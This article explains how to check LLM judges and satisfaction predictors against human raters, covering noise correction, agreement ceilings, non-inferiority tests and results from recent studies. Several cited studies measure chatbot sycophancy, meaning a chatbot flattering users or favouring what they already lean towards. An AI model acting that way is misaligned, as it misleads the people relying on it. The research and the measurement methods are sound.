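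### Correcting for noise in the ratings

The same model gives an estimate of how well a predictor tracks the true values, which nobody can observe. Call the predictor's scores P, the true values T and the panel mean M. M is T plus noise, and the noise has nothing to do with P, so P has the same covariance with M as with T. A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations (sd), which means that

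corr(P, M) = corr(P, T) × (sd of T / sd of M)

The ratio in brackets is the square root of the panel's reliability, because reliability is the variance of T divided by the variance of M. Rearranging gives the correction:

corr(P, T) = corr(P, M) / √reliability

After correcting for noise in the human ratings, the predictor's observed correlation of 0.70 becomes 0.70 / √0.75 = 0.81, which estimates its correlation with the true values. A single annotator correlates with the true values at 0.71 and the mean of two annotators at 0.82, so the predictor is about as accurate by this measure as the mean of two annotators.

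*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) measured this "rater equivalence". The researchers averaged the ratings of randomly chosen groups of participants and compared each group's average with the mean rating of everyone else. Groups of about two people matched that mean as well as a GPT-5 judge did. The judge was also closer to the mean of the other participants than 29 of the 36 individuals were. Larger groups of people did much better, but averaging several runs of the judge helped only a little, so most of its remaining error was probably a consistent difference from the group's ratings rather than random variation.

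The correction depends heavily on the estimated reliability of the human ratings. If the company estimated 0.60 instead of 0.75, the same predictor would appear to correlate with the true values at 0.90, and in a small study the corrected correlation can even exceed 1. It makes sense to report the uncorrected correlation and the reliability estimate alongside the corrected figure. The correction should also account only for unreliability in the human ratings, because also dividing by the square root of the predictor's own reliability would estimate the performance of a more consistent predictor than the one the company runs.

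*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that an LLM judge correlated at 0.715 with the mean of 16 expert raters, while pairs of experts correlated at only 0.158 on average. The paper uses the second figure as the human benchmark. A fairer benchmark is one expert's correlation with the mean of the other fifteen, which would be about 0.34 by the noise model. This cuts the judge's lead from 0.56 to 0.37. The mean of all 16 has a reliability of about 0.75, and correcting for that raises the judge's correlation to 0.83. The judge still looks considerably better than a typical expert from this panel, but agreement between experts varied a lot, and some pairs correlated as highly as 0.88.

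### Twenty systems above the supposed limit

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the idea that agreement between people limits machine performance. They collected six explicit statements of it from language technology research, some by leading figures in the field. One is that agreement between people "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". None of the six came with a source, and neither Boguslav and Cohen nor a professional literature-search service could find one.

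The search service then looked for counterexamples. Starting from around 100 papers, it found six that reported a total of 20 systems scoring above human-human agreement. The tasks included finding terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in trial testimony, and spotting stress errors by French speakers learning German. The median score of the 20 systems was 0.836, and the median human-human agreement was 0.75.

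The 20 cases came from a search for systems that beat the supposed limit, so they don't show how common this is. Many of the comparisons are also between a system's F1 score and a kappa between people. Boguslav and Cohen defend this for tasks such as marking names in a text, where chance agreement is close to zero and the two statistics are nearly equal. It doesn't work for telling lies from truth, because people often agree by chance on that task. Their kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20, which almost any useful system would exceed, although the system also beat people's raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance.

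A contest on building timelines from clinical notes is better evidence. Two annotators labelled each text, and an adjudicator then settled the final labels. Many systems equalled or exceeded the agreement between the two annotators, and a few also exceeded the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator, which was higher. In the second comparison, the systems and the annotators are judged against much the same reference.

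### A simulation with two annotators

Real studies can't show exactly why a system does well, so Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, built an artificial case in which they controlled everything:

1. Each item is a number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. An annotator labels it positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), so items with a high x usually get a positive label and items near zero get either label about equally often.
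2. Two annotators label 1,000 training items, half each. A standard statistical model, logistic regression, learns from these labels.
3. Both annotators and the model label 100 new items. The researchers compare the annotators with each other, and the model with each annotator.

Over 100 repetitions, the model's F1 score against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators' score against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappa values were about 0.35 and 0.16. The model learned from the same noisy labels, but fitting one smooth curve to 1,000 labels largely cancels out their noise.

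If each annotator has a 70% chance of labeling an item positive, two annotators working independently will agree on it 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A predictor that always labels it positive will match each annotator 70% of the time.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the annotators more consistent, made one stricter than the other, added noise to the model's answers, and hid information from the model. Differences in strictness helped the model because it learned a compromise between the two annotators, which was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

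### When the predictor lacks information

The result reversed only when the model had less information than the annotators. The annotators now based their labels on two numbers, but the model received only the first. Richie and colleagues tried 54 combinations of settings, with 400 runs of each. The model beat human-human agreement in all 18 combinations where it had the same information as the annotators, and fell below it in 8 of the other 36. In seven of those eight, the model's answers were noisy too. In the eighth, the annotators were all equally strict and very consistent, and the hidden number had half as much influence on their labels as the visible one.

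The noise model explains this pattern. Suppose a predictor captures a share q of the variation in true values and makes no other errors. It correlates with the true values at √q and with one annotator at √q × √r, which is higher than r, the correlation between two annotators, only if q is higher than r. The predictor can therefore agree with annotators more than they agree with each other if it misses less than half of the variation in true values when r is 0.50, or less than a fifth when r is 0.80.

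With customer calls, annotators may listen to the recording while the predictor reads only a transcript, so only the annotators can hear a customer sigh. Suppose tone of voice accounts for 30% of the variation in true values, and the predictor captures the rest perfectly. If the correlation between annotators, r, is 0.50, the predictor correlates with one annotator at 0.59, which is higher than human-human agreement. If r is 0.80, the predictor correlates with one annotator at 0.75, which is lower. The predictor already makes the best possible use of the transcript, so rewording its instructions wouldn't close that gap, but giving it the audio might.

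Richie and colleagues suspect that missing information also helped sustain the belief that human agreement limits how well programs can score. Older programs lacked much of the information human readers use, so they usually scored below human-human agreement. In Boguslav and Cohen's data, the systems that fell short had a median score of 0.59, compared with human-human agreement of 0.76. Programs also tend to do better on tasks where people agree more, which makes it look as if agreement limits their scores.

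### The same effect with yes-or-no labels

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) give a version of the argument in terms of accuracy in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They studied whether a chatbot that people talked to before making decisions favoured arguments for what each person was already inclined to do. Claude Sonnet 4 read about 10,000 conversations and recorded which arguments the chatbot had raised. Research assistants did the same for 160 of the conversations, with two assistants on each. The assistants agreed with each other 72.9% of the time and with Claude 79.0% of the time.

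Suppose each assistant is right with probability a and Claude with probability p, and their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between two assistants = a² + (1 − a)²

agreement between Claude and an assistant = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)

If each assistant is right 84% of the time (a = 0.84) and Claude is right 93% of the time (p = 0.93), two assistants should agree about 73% of the time, and Claude should agree with an assistant about 79% of the time. Both are close to the observed figures. Claude agrees with the assistants more than they agree with each other whenever it is more accurate than they are. A perfect Claude would agree with an assistant only when the assistant was right, so the highest possible agreement here is 84%.

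However, Conlon and Schwardmann chose these two accuracies to fit two agreement rates rather than measuring them. Some pair of accuracies would fit almost any two agreement rates, so the good fit is not evidence that Claude was right 93% of the time.

When Claude and the assistants rated the same conversations on a nine-point scale, the results were mixed. On how flattering the chatbot was, Claude's ratings correlated with an assistant's at 0.45, while the assistants' ratings correlated with each other at 0.22. On how much the chatbot agreed with the person, Claude's correlation with an assistant was lower than the correlation between assistants (0.30 against 0.42), though this difference could be due to chance. So an LLM judge can look better than a person on one question and worse on another, even with the same transcripts and the same people.

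The formulas give an implausible result when applied to satisfaction ratings. Among the cases with a clear winner in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, the LLM judges still matched an annotator more often (76.3%) than the annotators matched each other (65.1%). The formulas then imply that annotators were right 77% of the time and the judges 98%. The sample had only 175 pairs, so chance may have inflated the judges' figure, and the two agreement rates may come from different sets of pairs. The judges and annotators may also have made some of the same mistakes, which the formulas rule out by assumption.

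### Does higher agreement mean better judgement?

Several recent studies have found that LLM judges agree with human raters more than the raters agree with each other. Whether such a judge is better than a person depends first on how carefully the raters worked.

*Pander Score* (2026) compares an AI judge with human annotators fairly, but the annotators may not have worked very carefully. The researchers left out one annotator at a time, then compared that person's ratings and the judge's with the centre of the remaining annotators' ratings. On a question that required reading a chatbot's response, the judge correlated with this reference at 0.72 and the person left out at 0.51. Reading a typical item should have taken about 82 seconds, but the median annotator spent 49. On another question, which needed less reading, the judge led by only 0.05. The judge may have done better on the first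 question partly because it read the whole text.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowd workers rate 900 responses by AI assistants. OpenAI's o3 reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.583 with the workers' mean score, while individual workers reached 0.320 with the mean of the others. The researchers read cases where o3 and the workers differed and tended to side with o3. They suggest that the workers lacked knowledge or time. This review is better support for o3's ratings than the agreement figures alone, but the researchers also designed o3's rating task, so they and o3 may have applied the same standard for a good response.

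A predictor can also score above human-human agreement by learning a bias that the annotators share. In the earlier example, the annotators all reward polite agents, and the variation in their ratings is 30% users' satisfaction, 20% this shared habit and 50% noise. Now suppose a predictor's scores contain no noise, with a quarter of their variation coming from satisfaction and three quarters from the habit of rewarding politeness.

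| | One annotator | This predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another annotator | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Correlation with the mean of three other annotators | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Correlation with users' satisfaction | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The predictor easily beats the human benchmark but is worse than a single annotator at detecting how satisfied users were. Correcting for noise makes the problem worse by raising the predictor's score from 0.81 to 0.94, because the correction treats everything the annotators have in common as the truth. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) similarly warns that models can be more consistent than people while reproducing systematic biases.

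A predictor can also agree less with human raters because it lacks a habit they share. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), five people rated 73 AI responses for sycophancy and for refusing the user's request. The raters barely separated the two. A person's sycophancy score and reversed refusal score had a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.07 for the AI judge. If these are different qualities, the judge must lose some agreement with the raters by scoring them separately. Judges from three laboratories all separated them, but this may be a habit that language models share. The human raters also knew the study's hypotheses and were not independent, so their ratings can't settle whether the raters or the AI judges were right.

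### What it takes to prove that a predictor is better

Under certain assumptions, human ratings alone can be enough to prove that a program is more accurate than the raters. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to do this for tasks with fixed labels, by comparing the highest accuracy the raters could have with the lowest accuracy the program could have.

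How often annotators agree limits how accurate they can be. Two annotators agree at least as often as they are both right. If one being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. So if they are equally accurate, their accuracy can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate. Conlon and Schwardmann's assistants agreed 72.9% of the time, which would make them right at most 85% of the time. When annotators differ in accuracy, the bound is only guaranteed if it also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with herself. This makes the limit much higher for two people (93% in this case) but hardly changes it for a large panel.

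The program's accuracy is estimated by its agreement with the human labels, usually the majority label. The program and the majority may sometimes make the same error, which inflates the estimate. In other cases the program is right and the majority is wrong, which lowers it. Xu and colleagues assume that when the majority is wrong, the program is at least as likely to give the right label as any particular wrong one. Under that assumption, correct labels counted as errors are at least as common as shared errors counted as correct, so the program's true accuracy can't be lower than its agreement with the majority.

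If the program's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, it is more accurate than the average annotator. This test is stricter than requiring the program to agree with people more than they agree with each other. Claude would not pass it, because its 79% agreement with individual assistants exceeds their 73% agreement with each other but not the square root of that 73%, which is 85%.

Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, naming the most common colour or shape in a picture. Ten people labelled 100 pictures for each task, and both assumptions held. Where the people's labels were wrong, the weaker of two programs was right 58% of the time on shapes, and the stronger one 89%. But these programs detected and counted the objects in a picture, so they were unlikely to make the same mistakes as people estimating by eye.

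Xu and colleagues then applied the method to published results. One test had 10,000 sentence pairs, and the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. A model called SemBERT matched the majority label 91.9% of the time, while the annotators' average accuracy could be at most 90.4%. Allowing for sampling error, and using a slightly less strict limit of 87.9%, the researchers were over 99.9% confident that SemBERT was more accurate than the annotators were on average. That figure accounts only for sampling error, not for the chance that SemBERT, which learned from human labels, had picked up errors that annotators share.

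An invented example shows what happens if a satisfaction predictor picks up such errors. A large panel labels 100 conversations "satisfied" or "dissatisfied". In 80 of them, each annotator has an 87% chance of being right. In the other 20, a polite agent failed to help, and each annotator has only a 35% chance of noticing that the customer was unhappy. The average annotator is right 77% of the time, and two annotators agree 73% of the time, so the upper limit on their average accuracy is 85%. The majority label is right in the 80 ordinary conversations and wrong in the 20 polite failures. A predictor matches the majority in 72 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, or 90% overall. Because 90% is above the 85% limit, the predictor would count as better than the average annotator under Xu and colleagues' test. But it is right in only 72 + 2 = 74 conversations, compared with 77 for the average annotator.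 It fails their second assumption because it repeats nearly all of the majority's mistakes.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions. For satisfaction, the closest thing to a true label is the user's own rating. A company could take conversations where the user and the annotators' majority disagree and count how often the predictor matches the user's rating. It could also compare how well the predictor and a single annotator each correlate with user ratings. Those ratings are noisy too, but if the noise is independent, it lowers both correlations by the same factor and doesn't change which is higher.

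## Statistical tests for letting a predictor stand in for a human rater

A predictor that matches human raters on 100 conversations may do worse on the next 100, because small samples vary by chance. A company that wants to replace an annotator with a predictor therefore needs a statistical test as well as a human benchmark. It also has to decide how much accuracy it would give up for a much cheaper rater.

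### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The usual significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the predictor and the annotator are equally good. A small study rarely provides enough evidence to reject that assumption, so it tends to show no significant difference even when the predictor is clearly worse.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the predictor and the human rater differ by more than an agreed margin, rather than the usual assumption of no difference. They count as equivalent only if the data rule out a difference that large. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the predictor is worse by more than the margin and the other to rule out that it is better by more than that. If each test uses a 5% significance level, this amounts to checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely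 inside the margin.

Suppose two companies each compare how often a predictor and an annotator match a panel's label. Both decided beforehand that a gap of up to 5 percentage points wouldn't matter.

| | Small study | Large study |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 2,500 |
| Predictor's agreement minus the annotator's | −4 points | −3 points |
| 95% interval | −14 to +6 | −5.0 to −1.0 |
| Significant difference | No | Yes |
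| 90% interval | −12 to +4 | −4.6 to −1.4 |
| Equivalent within 5 points | Not shown | Yes |

The small study found no significant difference, but the predictor could easily be 12 points worse than a human rater. The large study found a real difference that is too small to matter. The companies have to choose the margin, meaning how much worse the predictor is allowed to be, before they see the results. Otherwise the company with the small study could pick a margin of 13 points and pass.

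*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reports an equivalence test on GPT-4o mini. The researchers replaced each human annotator's labels in turn with the model's and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha for the group. For film ratings, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the test established equivalence (p = 0.004). For judgments of whether political statements were true, alpha was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the model, but the test did not establish equivalence (p = 0.155).

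The second result is weak evidence about the model. He and colleagues calculated the margin from the difference in alpha between two groups of people. For the political statements, the margin averaged 0.034 over ten runs with a standard deviation of 0.030, so in some runs it was probably so close to zero that hardly any rater could have passed. The human labels also agreed so little with each other that even random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090. The exact p-values are doubtful too, because on the film ratings they tended to fall as the researchers resampled the same data more times, even though resampling adds no new information.

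An equivalence test also has the drawback of failing a predictor that is much better than the annotator. A company that wants to replace annotators only needs to rule out that the predictor is worse by more than the margin. The one-sided test for this is called a non-inferiority test.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a non-inferiority test for this decision. It needs at least three annotators who have rated the same conversations, and it works as follows:

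1. Leave out one annotator. For each conversation, measure how close the predictor's rating and the left-out annotator's rating are to the ratings of the others. For scores, the measure is root-mean-square error, and for labels it is the share of the others who gave the same label.
2. Count how often the predictor is at least as close as the annotator, and how often the annotator is at least as close as the predictor. A tie counts for both.
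3. Test whether the predictor's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the predictor's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests.
5. Count the annotators the predictor has beaten. It passes if it has beaten at least half of them.

In the refund conversation, the annotators gave 4, 5 and 3, and the predictor gave 4. When the first annotator is left out, the remaining ratings are 5 and 3, and the predictor ties with the first annotator because both gave 4. When the second is left out, the remaining ratings are 4 and 3. The predictor's error is √((0² + 1²)/2) = 0.71 and the annotator's is √((1² + 2²)/2) = 1.58, so the predictor is closer. The errors are the same when the third is left out, so the predictor is closer there too.

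One conversation can't settle the matter, so suppose the company does this for 100 conversations. The test statistic for each annotator is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of conversations and d is the annotator's share minus the predictor's share. To get s, score each conversation 1 if the annotator was closer, −1 if the predictor was closer and 0 for a tie, and take the standard deviation of these scores.

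| Annotator left out | Predictor closer | Annotator closer | Tie | p-value, no margin | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 25 | 55 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Second | 35 | 15 | 50 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Third | 29 | 20 | 51 | 0.10 | 0.004 |

For the third annotator, d is 0.20 − 0.29 = −0.09 and s is 0.70. With a margin of 0.1, t is (−0.09 − 0.1) / 0.070 = −2.7, which gives a p-value of 0.004. After correction for three tests, one win counts if the smallest p-value is at most 0.009, two if the second smallest is at most 0.018, and three if the largest is at most 0.027. With the margin, the predictor beats the second and third annotators, so its winning rate is two thirds and it passes. Without the margin, it beats only the second annotator and fails.

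The choice of margin can therefore determine whether a predictor passes. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, with smaller values when the annotators agree poorly. In their data, almost every model failed when the margin was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3. A company should say why it chose its margin and report whether a smaller one would have changed the result.

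The recommended measure for comparing several predictors is the average share of conversations in which the predictor was at least as close, 80% in this example. A predictor that always outputs the annotators' mean scores 100%, the highest possible figure, so the test favours predictors that give middling scores when annotators disagree.

The researchers tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. When they prompted the models without examples, none passed on the MT-Bench chatbot comparisons. Results also varied between questions about the same text. In a dataset of replies offering emotional support, all the models passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities. A satisfaction predictor could similarly pass on whether a customer found an answer clear but fail on whether she felt understood.

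A high pass rate is easier to get when nearly all ratings are the same. Suppose three experts agree that the customer was satisfied in 90 of 100 conversations and dissatisfied in the other 10. A program that always answers "satisfied" ties with each expert on 90 conversations and loses on 10, so d is 0.10. With the recommended margin of 0.2 for experts, t is (0.10 − 0.20) / 0.030 = −3.3. The program is counted as beating all three experts and passes, although it identifies none of the 10 dissatisfied customers.

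In one set of summaries, people gave 89% the top score for consistency with the source. Mistral 7B, a small model, also gave mostly top scores, and it was the only model to pass the test for consistency with basic prompting. For skewed ratings like these, Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to the rarer labels. Measuring recall on dissatisfied conversations would also help identify a predictor that rates almost every conversation as satisfactory.

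### When different people rate different conversations

The Alternative Annotator Test compares the predictor with individual human raters, so each of them has to rate many of the same conversations. In crowd work, one person may rate only five. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by some of the researchers who developed the original test, presents a version for such data.

The test draws a random sample of the conversations, with replacement, and three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the three ratings, replaces one of them with the predictor's rating, and calculates alpha again. The test repeats this procedure hundreds of times. The predictor passes if alpha falls by less than the margin in at least 95% of the runs.

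The default margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 − alpha). If people's alpha is 0.50, swapping in the predictor can lower it by up to 0.05 and still pass, but if it is 0.90, by only 0.01. The test is therefore more lenient when people agree less, whereas the advice for the older test was to be stricter in that case. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a predictor giving random answers could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The annotators in the persona study had a kappa of 0.19, which would be just below a similar threshold for kappa.

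The researchers also counted the test's correct decisions in simulations, where they knew which predictors were more accurate than the simulated people. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of the more accurate predictors and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate ones. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, it accepted a larger share of the more accurate predictors than the Alternative Annotator Test or a one-sided version of He and colleagues' test.

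On 20 real datasets, language models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The dataset affected the result more than the model did. In one dataset of images with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people's errors are independent and the question has a right answer. The test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators.

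A predictor that agrees with annotators overall may still disagree with some groups of them. Omar and colleagues tested this with safety ratings of chatbot conversations from annotators in 13 overlapping demographic groups. Four models passed when the ratings came from all annotators. Of these, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### Judge's Verdict and the spread of human agreement

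Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, take a different approach, in which an LLM judge has to resemble a typical human rater. Three experts and 54 language models scored 1,994 answers against reference answers as wrong, partly right or right. The judges had to get through two stages:

1. A judge's scores must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with the mean of the three experts' scores. This removed 18 of the 54.
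2. The researchers calculated the judge's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the experts' kappa with each other, which averaged 0.801. The distance is

z = (judge's average kappa − human average) / standard deviation of the human kappas

A judge counts as "human-like" if its z is between −1 and 1, as it was for 23 models. Four more had z above 1, and Han and colleagues call these "super-consistent". The rule flags these four for agreeing too much but still places them in the top tier with the other 23. The researchers leave open whether the four are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people disagree about. A judge with less noise than a single expert would likely show higher agreement, so the label alone is no reason to avoid these models.

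The spread in human agreement is a bigger problem. Three experts form only three pairs, so the standard deviation comes from three numbers. If their kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the standard deviation is 0.008, and a judge at 0.78 fails. If two careful experts instead have a kappa of 0.90 with each other and 0.60 with a careless third, the average falls to 0.70 and the standard deviation rises to 0.14, so any judge between 0.56 and 0.84 counts as human-like. A judge at 0.57 would pass although it agrees with the experts less than the careless one does. A judge at 0.85 would count as unusually consistent although the two careful experts agree at 0.90. Poor human ratings therefore make the test easier to pass, and so does a wide spread between good raters.

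The published z-scores also don't fit a human average of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B has a z of +0.61, even though its kappa of 0.798 is below that average. The scores fit an average of about 0.78 and a standard deviation of around 0.025, possibly because the researchers recalculated the human average for each model added to the group. If they had kept 0.801 with the same standard deviation, only about a dozen judges would have reached the top tier, and none would have been super-consistent.

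Unlike the non-inferiority tests, the rule does not account for sampling error in the judge's own kappa. This error is small with nearly 2,000 answers, but a company that used the same method on 100 conversations could easily pass or fail a judge by chance.

### Calibrating a predictor of averages

Some companies need only an average, such as satisfaction across all refund conversations. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) treats a language model as an estimator of such averages and gives a procedure for checking it against human data first.

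Calibration measures two errors. The first is the model's bias, or how far its estimate is from the human average in each condition (a type of conversation, for example). The second is how often the model mistakes one condition for another, which the procedure measures on a separate validation sample. Decision rules then determine whether the model is good enough to use.

The theory behind this rests on a standard identity. If people's responses in a condition have mean μ and variance v, and the model predicts e for everyone, then

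expected squared error = v + (μ − e)²

No model can remove v, because people in the same condition differ. If the model's bias, e − μ, is zero, its prediction is as good as any single prediction can be. Yang proves that a model trained on enough representative data approaches an error of v plus the square of a remaining bias, but not that this bias is small, which only human ratings can show. Yang also excludes safety-critical uses and situations with no counterpart in the training data.

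A company could apply the same idea to satisfaction scores. Suppose the predictor's scores for refund conversations average 3.5, while users' own ratings average 3.2. The company subtracts 0.3 from future predictions for refund conversations, then checks the correction on new ones. If it mistakes a tenth of refund conversations for delivery conversations, which users rate 4.0 on average, its estimate for refunds is off by another 0.08.

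The check should be an equivalence test. If users' ratings vary around the corrected predictions with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the company needs about 390 ratings to establish that the corrected average is within 0.1 points of the true average rating. This assumes that the corrected average exactly matches the average rating in the new sample. Any gap between them would increase the number of ratings needed.

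### Modelling human and model errors together

The tests so far produce a yes or no for the predictor as a whole. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, instead estimate how certain each verdict is when people and LLM judges disagree. Their method is for pairwise comparisons, such as which of two conversations left the user more satisfied, and it separates three causes of conflict:

- The pair itself may be close. Each pair has a strength of preference, θ, and a level of ambiguity, which together give the probabilities of "A", "tie" and "B".
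- Human raters make characteristic errors. Each rater has a table of how often she reports each answer when her underlying verdict is "A", "tie" or "B".
- LLM judges may favour whichever option comes first. Each judge has a position bias, β, which favours A when A comes first and B when B comes first.

Showing each pair to the judge in both orders separates its preference, θ, from its position bias, β. The log odds that the judge picks A over B are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B does. If these values are 1.6 and −0.4, then θ is (1.6 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.3 and β is (1.6 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.5. This judge picks A over B by about five to one when A comes first, but B over A by three to two when B comes first. Without the position bias, it would pick A over B by 1.8 to one.

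Raters also need to be able to answer "tie". If they have to pick one of two conversations and they split evenly, nobody can tell whether they all found the two equally good or half strongly preferred one and half the other.

The method updates its estimates as new comparisons arrive. In a synthetic test with 1,000 comparisons, two human raters and two LLM judges, it recovered the biases that Zhang and colleagues had built in. On real ratings of summaries, it detected order effects in LLM judgments, and its estimates were less certain where people disagreed more. A company could send the uncertain cases to a person.

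BayesJudge doesn't determine whether a predictor can replace people. It assumes that raters are more likely to report their underlying verdict than any other answer, and that their error rates don't depend on the conversation. If all raters favour polite agents, the method can't distinguish this bias from a real preference.

### More conversations or more ratings for each

All these methods need human ratings, and a company has to decide how to spread them across conversations. With 600 ratings, it could have 600 conversations rated once or 100 rated six times. Suppose the true values and the rater noise each have a variance of 0.5, as in the earlier examples.

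| Ratings per conversation | Conversations | Standard error of average satisfaction | Mean absolute error of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.041 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.058 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.076 | 0.23 |

For estimating an average, one rating per conversation is best, because each new conversation helps average out both the differences between conversations and the rater noise, while a second rating of the same conversation reduces only the rater noise. Extra ratings can still be worthwhile for comparing predictors, as the last column shows. When the reference is a single noisy rating, even a perfect predictor appears to be off by 0.56 points, which hides small differences between predictors. A predictor that is always 0.1 points too high has a mean absolute error only 0.006 above a perfect predictor's with one rating per conversation, but 0.027 above it with 25.

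In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off by simulation. They generated ratings that resembled those in real datasets of offensive and toxic comments, along with responses from an ideal model and a slightly distorted one, then measured how reliably a test could tell the two models apart.

Whether it was better to have more items or more ratings per item depended on the measure. For mean absolute error, fewer items with more ratings of each worked better, in some cases as many as 100 per item. Even with 1,000 items, the comparison needed at least 25 ratings per item to reach significance. For the share of items on which one model was closer to the human mean, more items were better. A little noise in an item's score often doesn't change which model is closer, so extra ratings of the same item add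 less.

A company shouldn't take the figure of 100 literally, because the original datasets had five ratings per item and the results beyond that are extrapolated. The simulation also added a response from each model with every added human rating, so part of the benefit came from averaging the models' own noise. Running a predictor again costs far less than hiring another annotator.

Other research favours more items for some purposes. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This doesn't contradict Homan and colleagues if the rankings are based on average scores, which benefit most from additional items.

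More recent work confirms that no single number of ratings suits every study. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), a total of 1,000 ratings was enough to detect a difference in mean absolute error under two ways of resampling the data, with 100 ratings per item under one and 40 under the other. For accuracy and recall, changing the resampling method raised the total needed from 500 ratings to 2,500. Omar and colleagues found that three ratings per item was the most efficient choice for their replacement test, and that models that passed with 300 items typically needed only about 110 items to pass.

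A sensible plan for a company is to collect three ratings each for 100 to 200 conversations and spend the rest of the budget on single ratings of other conversations. The first set is enough to estimate human-human agreement and run a replacement test. If unhappy customers are rare, the company should add conversations that are likely to be bad and correct for the oversampling when it calculates averages. Each conversation has only one user, so the company can reduce noise in user ratings only by collecting them from more users.

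## How closely current predictors match human raters

Recent studies report agreement between predictors and human raters ranging from 0.35 to 0.87. Much of that variation comes from how the studies measured agreement. Some compared the predictor with one person and others with the average rating from ten people, and most used simulated customers. Only two of the six studies below directly report how well the human raters agreed with each other, so for the other four it is hard to say whether the predictor did as well as a person.

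### Simulated customers and outside annotators

In *Interpretable Satisfaction Modeling in Sales Dialogues*, Krawczyk, Kasicka and colleagues (2026) at the telecoms company Orange found that an LLM judge's satisfaction scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the mean rating of three human annotators across 104 conversations. The annotators rated satisfaction from 1 to 5. The conversations came from a set of 5,200 about buying phones and phone plans, each about 12 turns long, in which GPT-4o-mini played the sales agent and Gemini 1.5 Flash played the customers. The judge, built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored all 5,200.

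The researchers don't report how well the three annotators agreed with each other, so it's unclear whether 0.78 is better than a person would do. Under the noise model, the judge does better than a typical annotator if the correlation between annotators is below about 0.70.

Krawczyk and colleagues then trained two cheaper predictors to reproduce the judge's ratings. One used 91 measurements of the conversation, such as how many offers the customer accepted or rejected, and the other used the text. The text model matched the judge more closely, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.82. But both models had a correlation of 0.75 with the mean human rating, so the additional patterns the text model learned were probably specific to the judge.

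The two copies also explained 78% and 81% of the variation in the human means, which implies ordinary (Pearson) correlations of at least 0.88 and 0.90. These are much higher than the Spearman correlation of 0.75, probably because the conversations fall into groups, such as completed and failed sales, and the predictors separate the groups well but are worse at ordering conversations within them. Nearly all of the first model's most important measurements were about whether the customer bought something, so a predictor might do well on this test largely by detecting whether the sale went through.

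*Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial platforms for testing voice agents. AI callers phoned a customer-support agent that handles questions about loans and property closings. For each of 60 calls, ten crowd workers listened to at least 80% of the recording and rated satisfaction from 1 to 5. The platforms received only the transcripts, and the researchers compared each platform's scores with the median of the ten ratings.

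| Platform | Correlation with the human median | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evalion | 0.755 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Coval | 0.697 | 0.78 | 1.07 |
| Cekura | 0.658 | 0.76 | 1.07 |

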